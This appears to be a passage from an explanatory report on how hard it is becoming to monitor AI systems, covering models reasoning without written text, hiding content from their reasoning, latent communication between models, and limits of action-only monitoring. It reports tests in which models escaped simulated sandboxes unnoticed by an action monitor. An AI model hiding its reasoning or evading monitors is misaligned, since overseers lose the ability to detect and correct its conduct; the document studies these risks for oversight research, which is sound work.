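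A model can also work something out without writing it down, and then even the provider has no text to read. Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change OpenAI says it didn't intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a wider decline. According to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve much harder maths problems without written working than earlier ones could. They are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The tests don't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

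*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Later training, through reinforcement learning or on text written by other models, can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. A model's ability to work without written reasoning and its control over that reasoning are both imperfect measures of how well anyone can monitor it. But better text prediction is a large part of what developers aim for, so the trend toward doing more without written reasoning is unlikely to reverse by itself.

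The experimental systems in which models exchange internal representations also leave no readable text in a trace. A model normally uses a long list of internal numbers to choose one token, but in these systems it passes the numbers straight to another model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Only a small part of that may be useful information, but the larger capacity is why researchers hope to lose less in each handoff. A single model can also reason with these internal numbers instead of text. The experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will replace reasoning in text.

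### Is it enough to check actions?

These worries matter less if operators can check what a system does without knowing why, and for the refund assistant they largely can. The code that compares each payment with the order record works equally well whether the drafting model reasons in English, in encrypted text or not at all. A written explanation wouldn't add much certainty because, like a citation, it may not be what produced the decision.

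Checking actions one at a time can't establish that the model treats customers fairly. Suppose it approves 60% of claims written in fluent English and 50% of equally good claims written in broken English. Each decision could look reasonable on its own. The shop could find the gap by comparing approval rates, but it would need about 400 claims of each kind to detect it reliably. If the model's written reasoning accurately reflected how it decided, one sentence might reveal the problem in the first claim.

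The case that operators can limit a system and reconstruct what it did is much weaker for agents that can run arbitrary code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the UK AISI tests that 凤凰网 summarises, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. Recent models escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed more often than earlier ones. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so the strength of the sandbox still mattered a great deal.

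Action checks are most reliable when enforced limits leave few possible actions to check. A monitor for a refund workflow has to recognise a bad payment among requests with the same few fields, while a monitor for an agent with shell access has to predict what a program will do before it runs.
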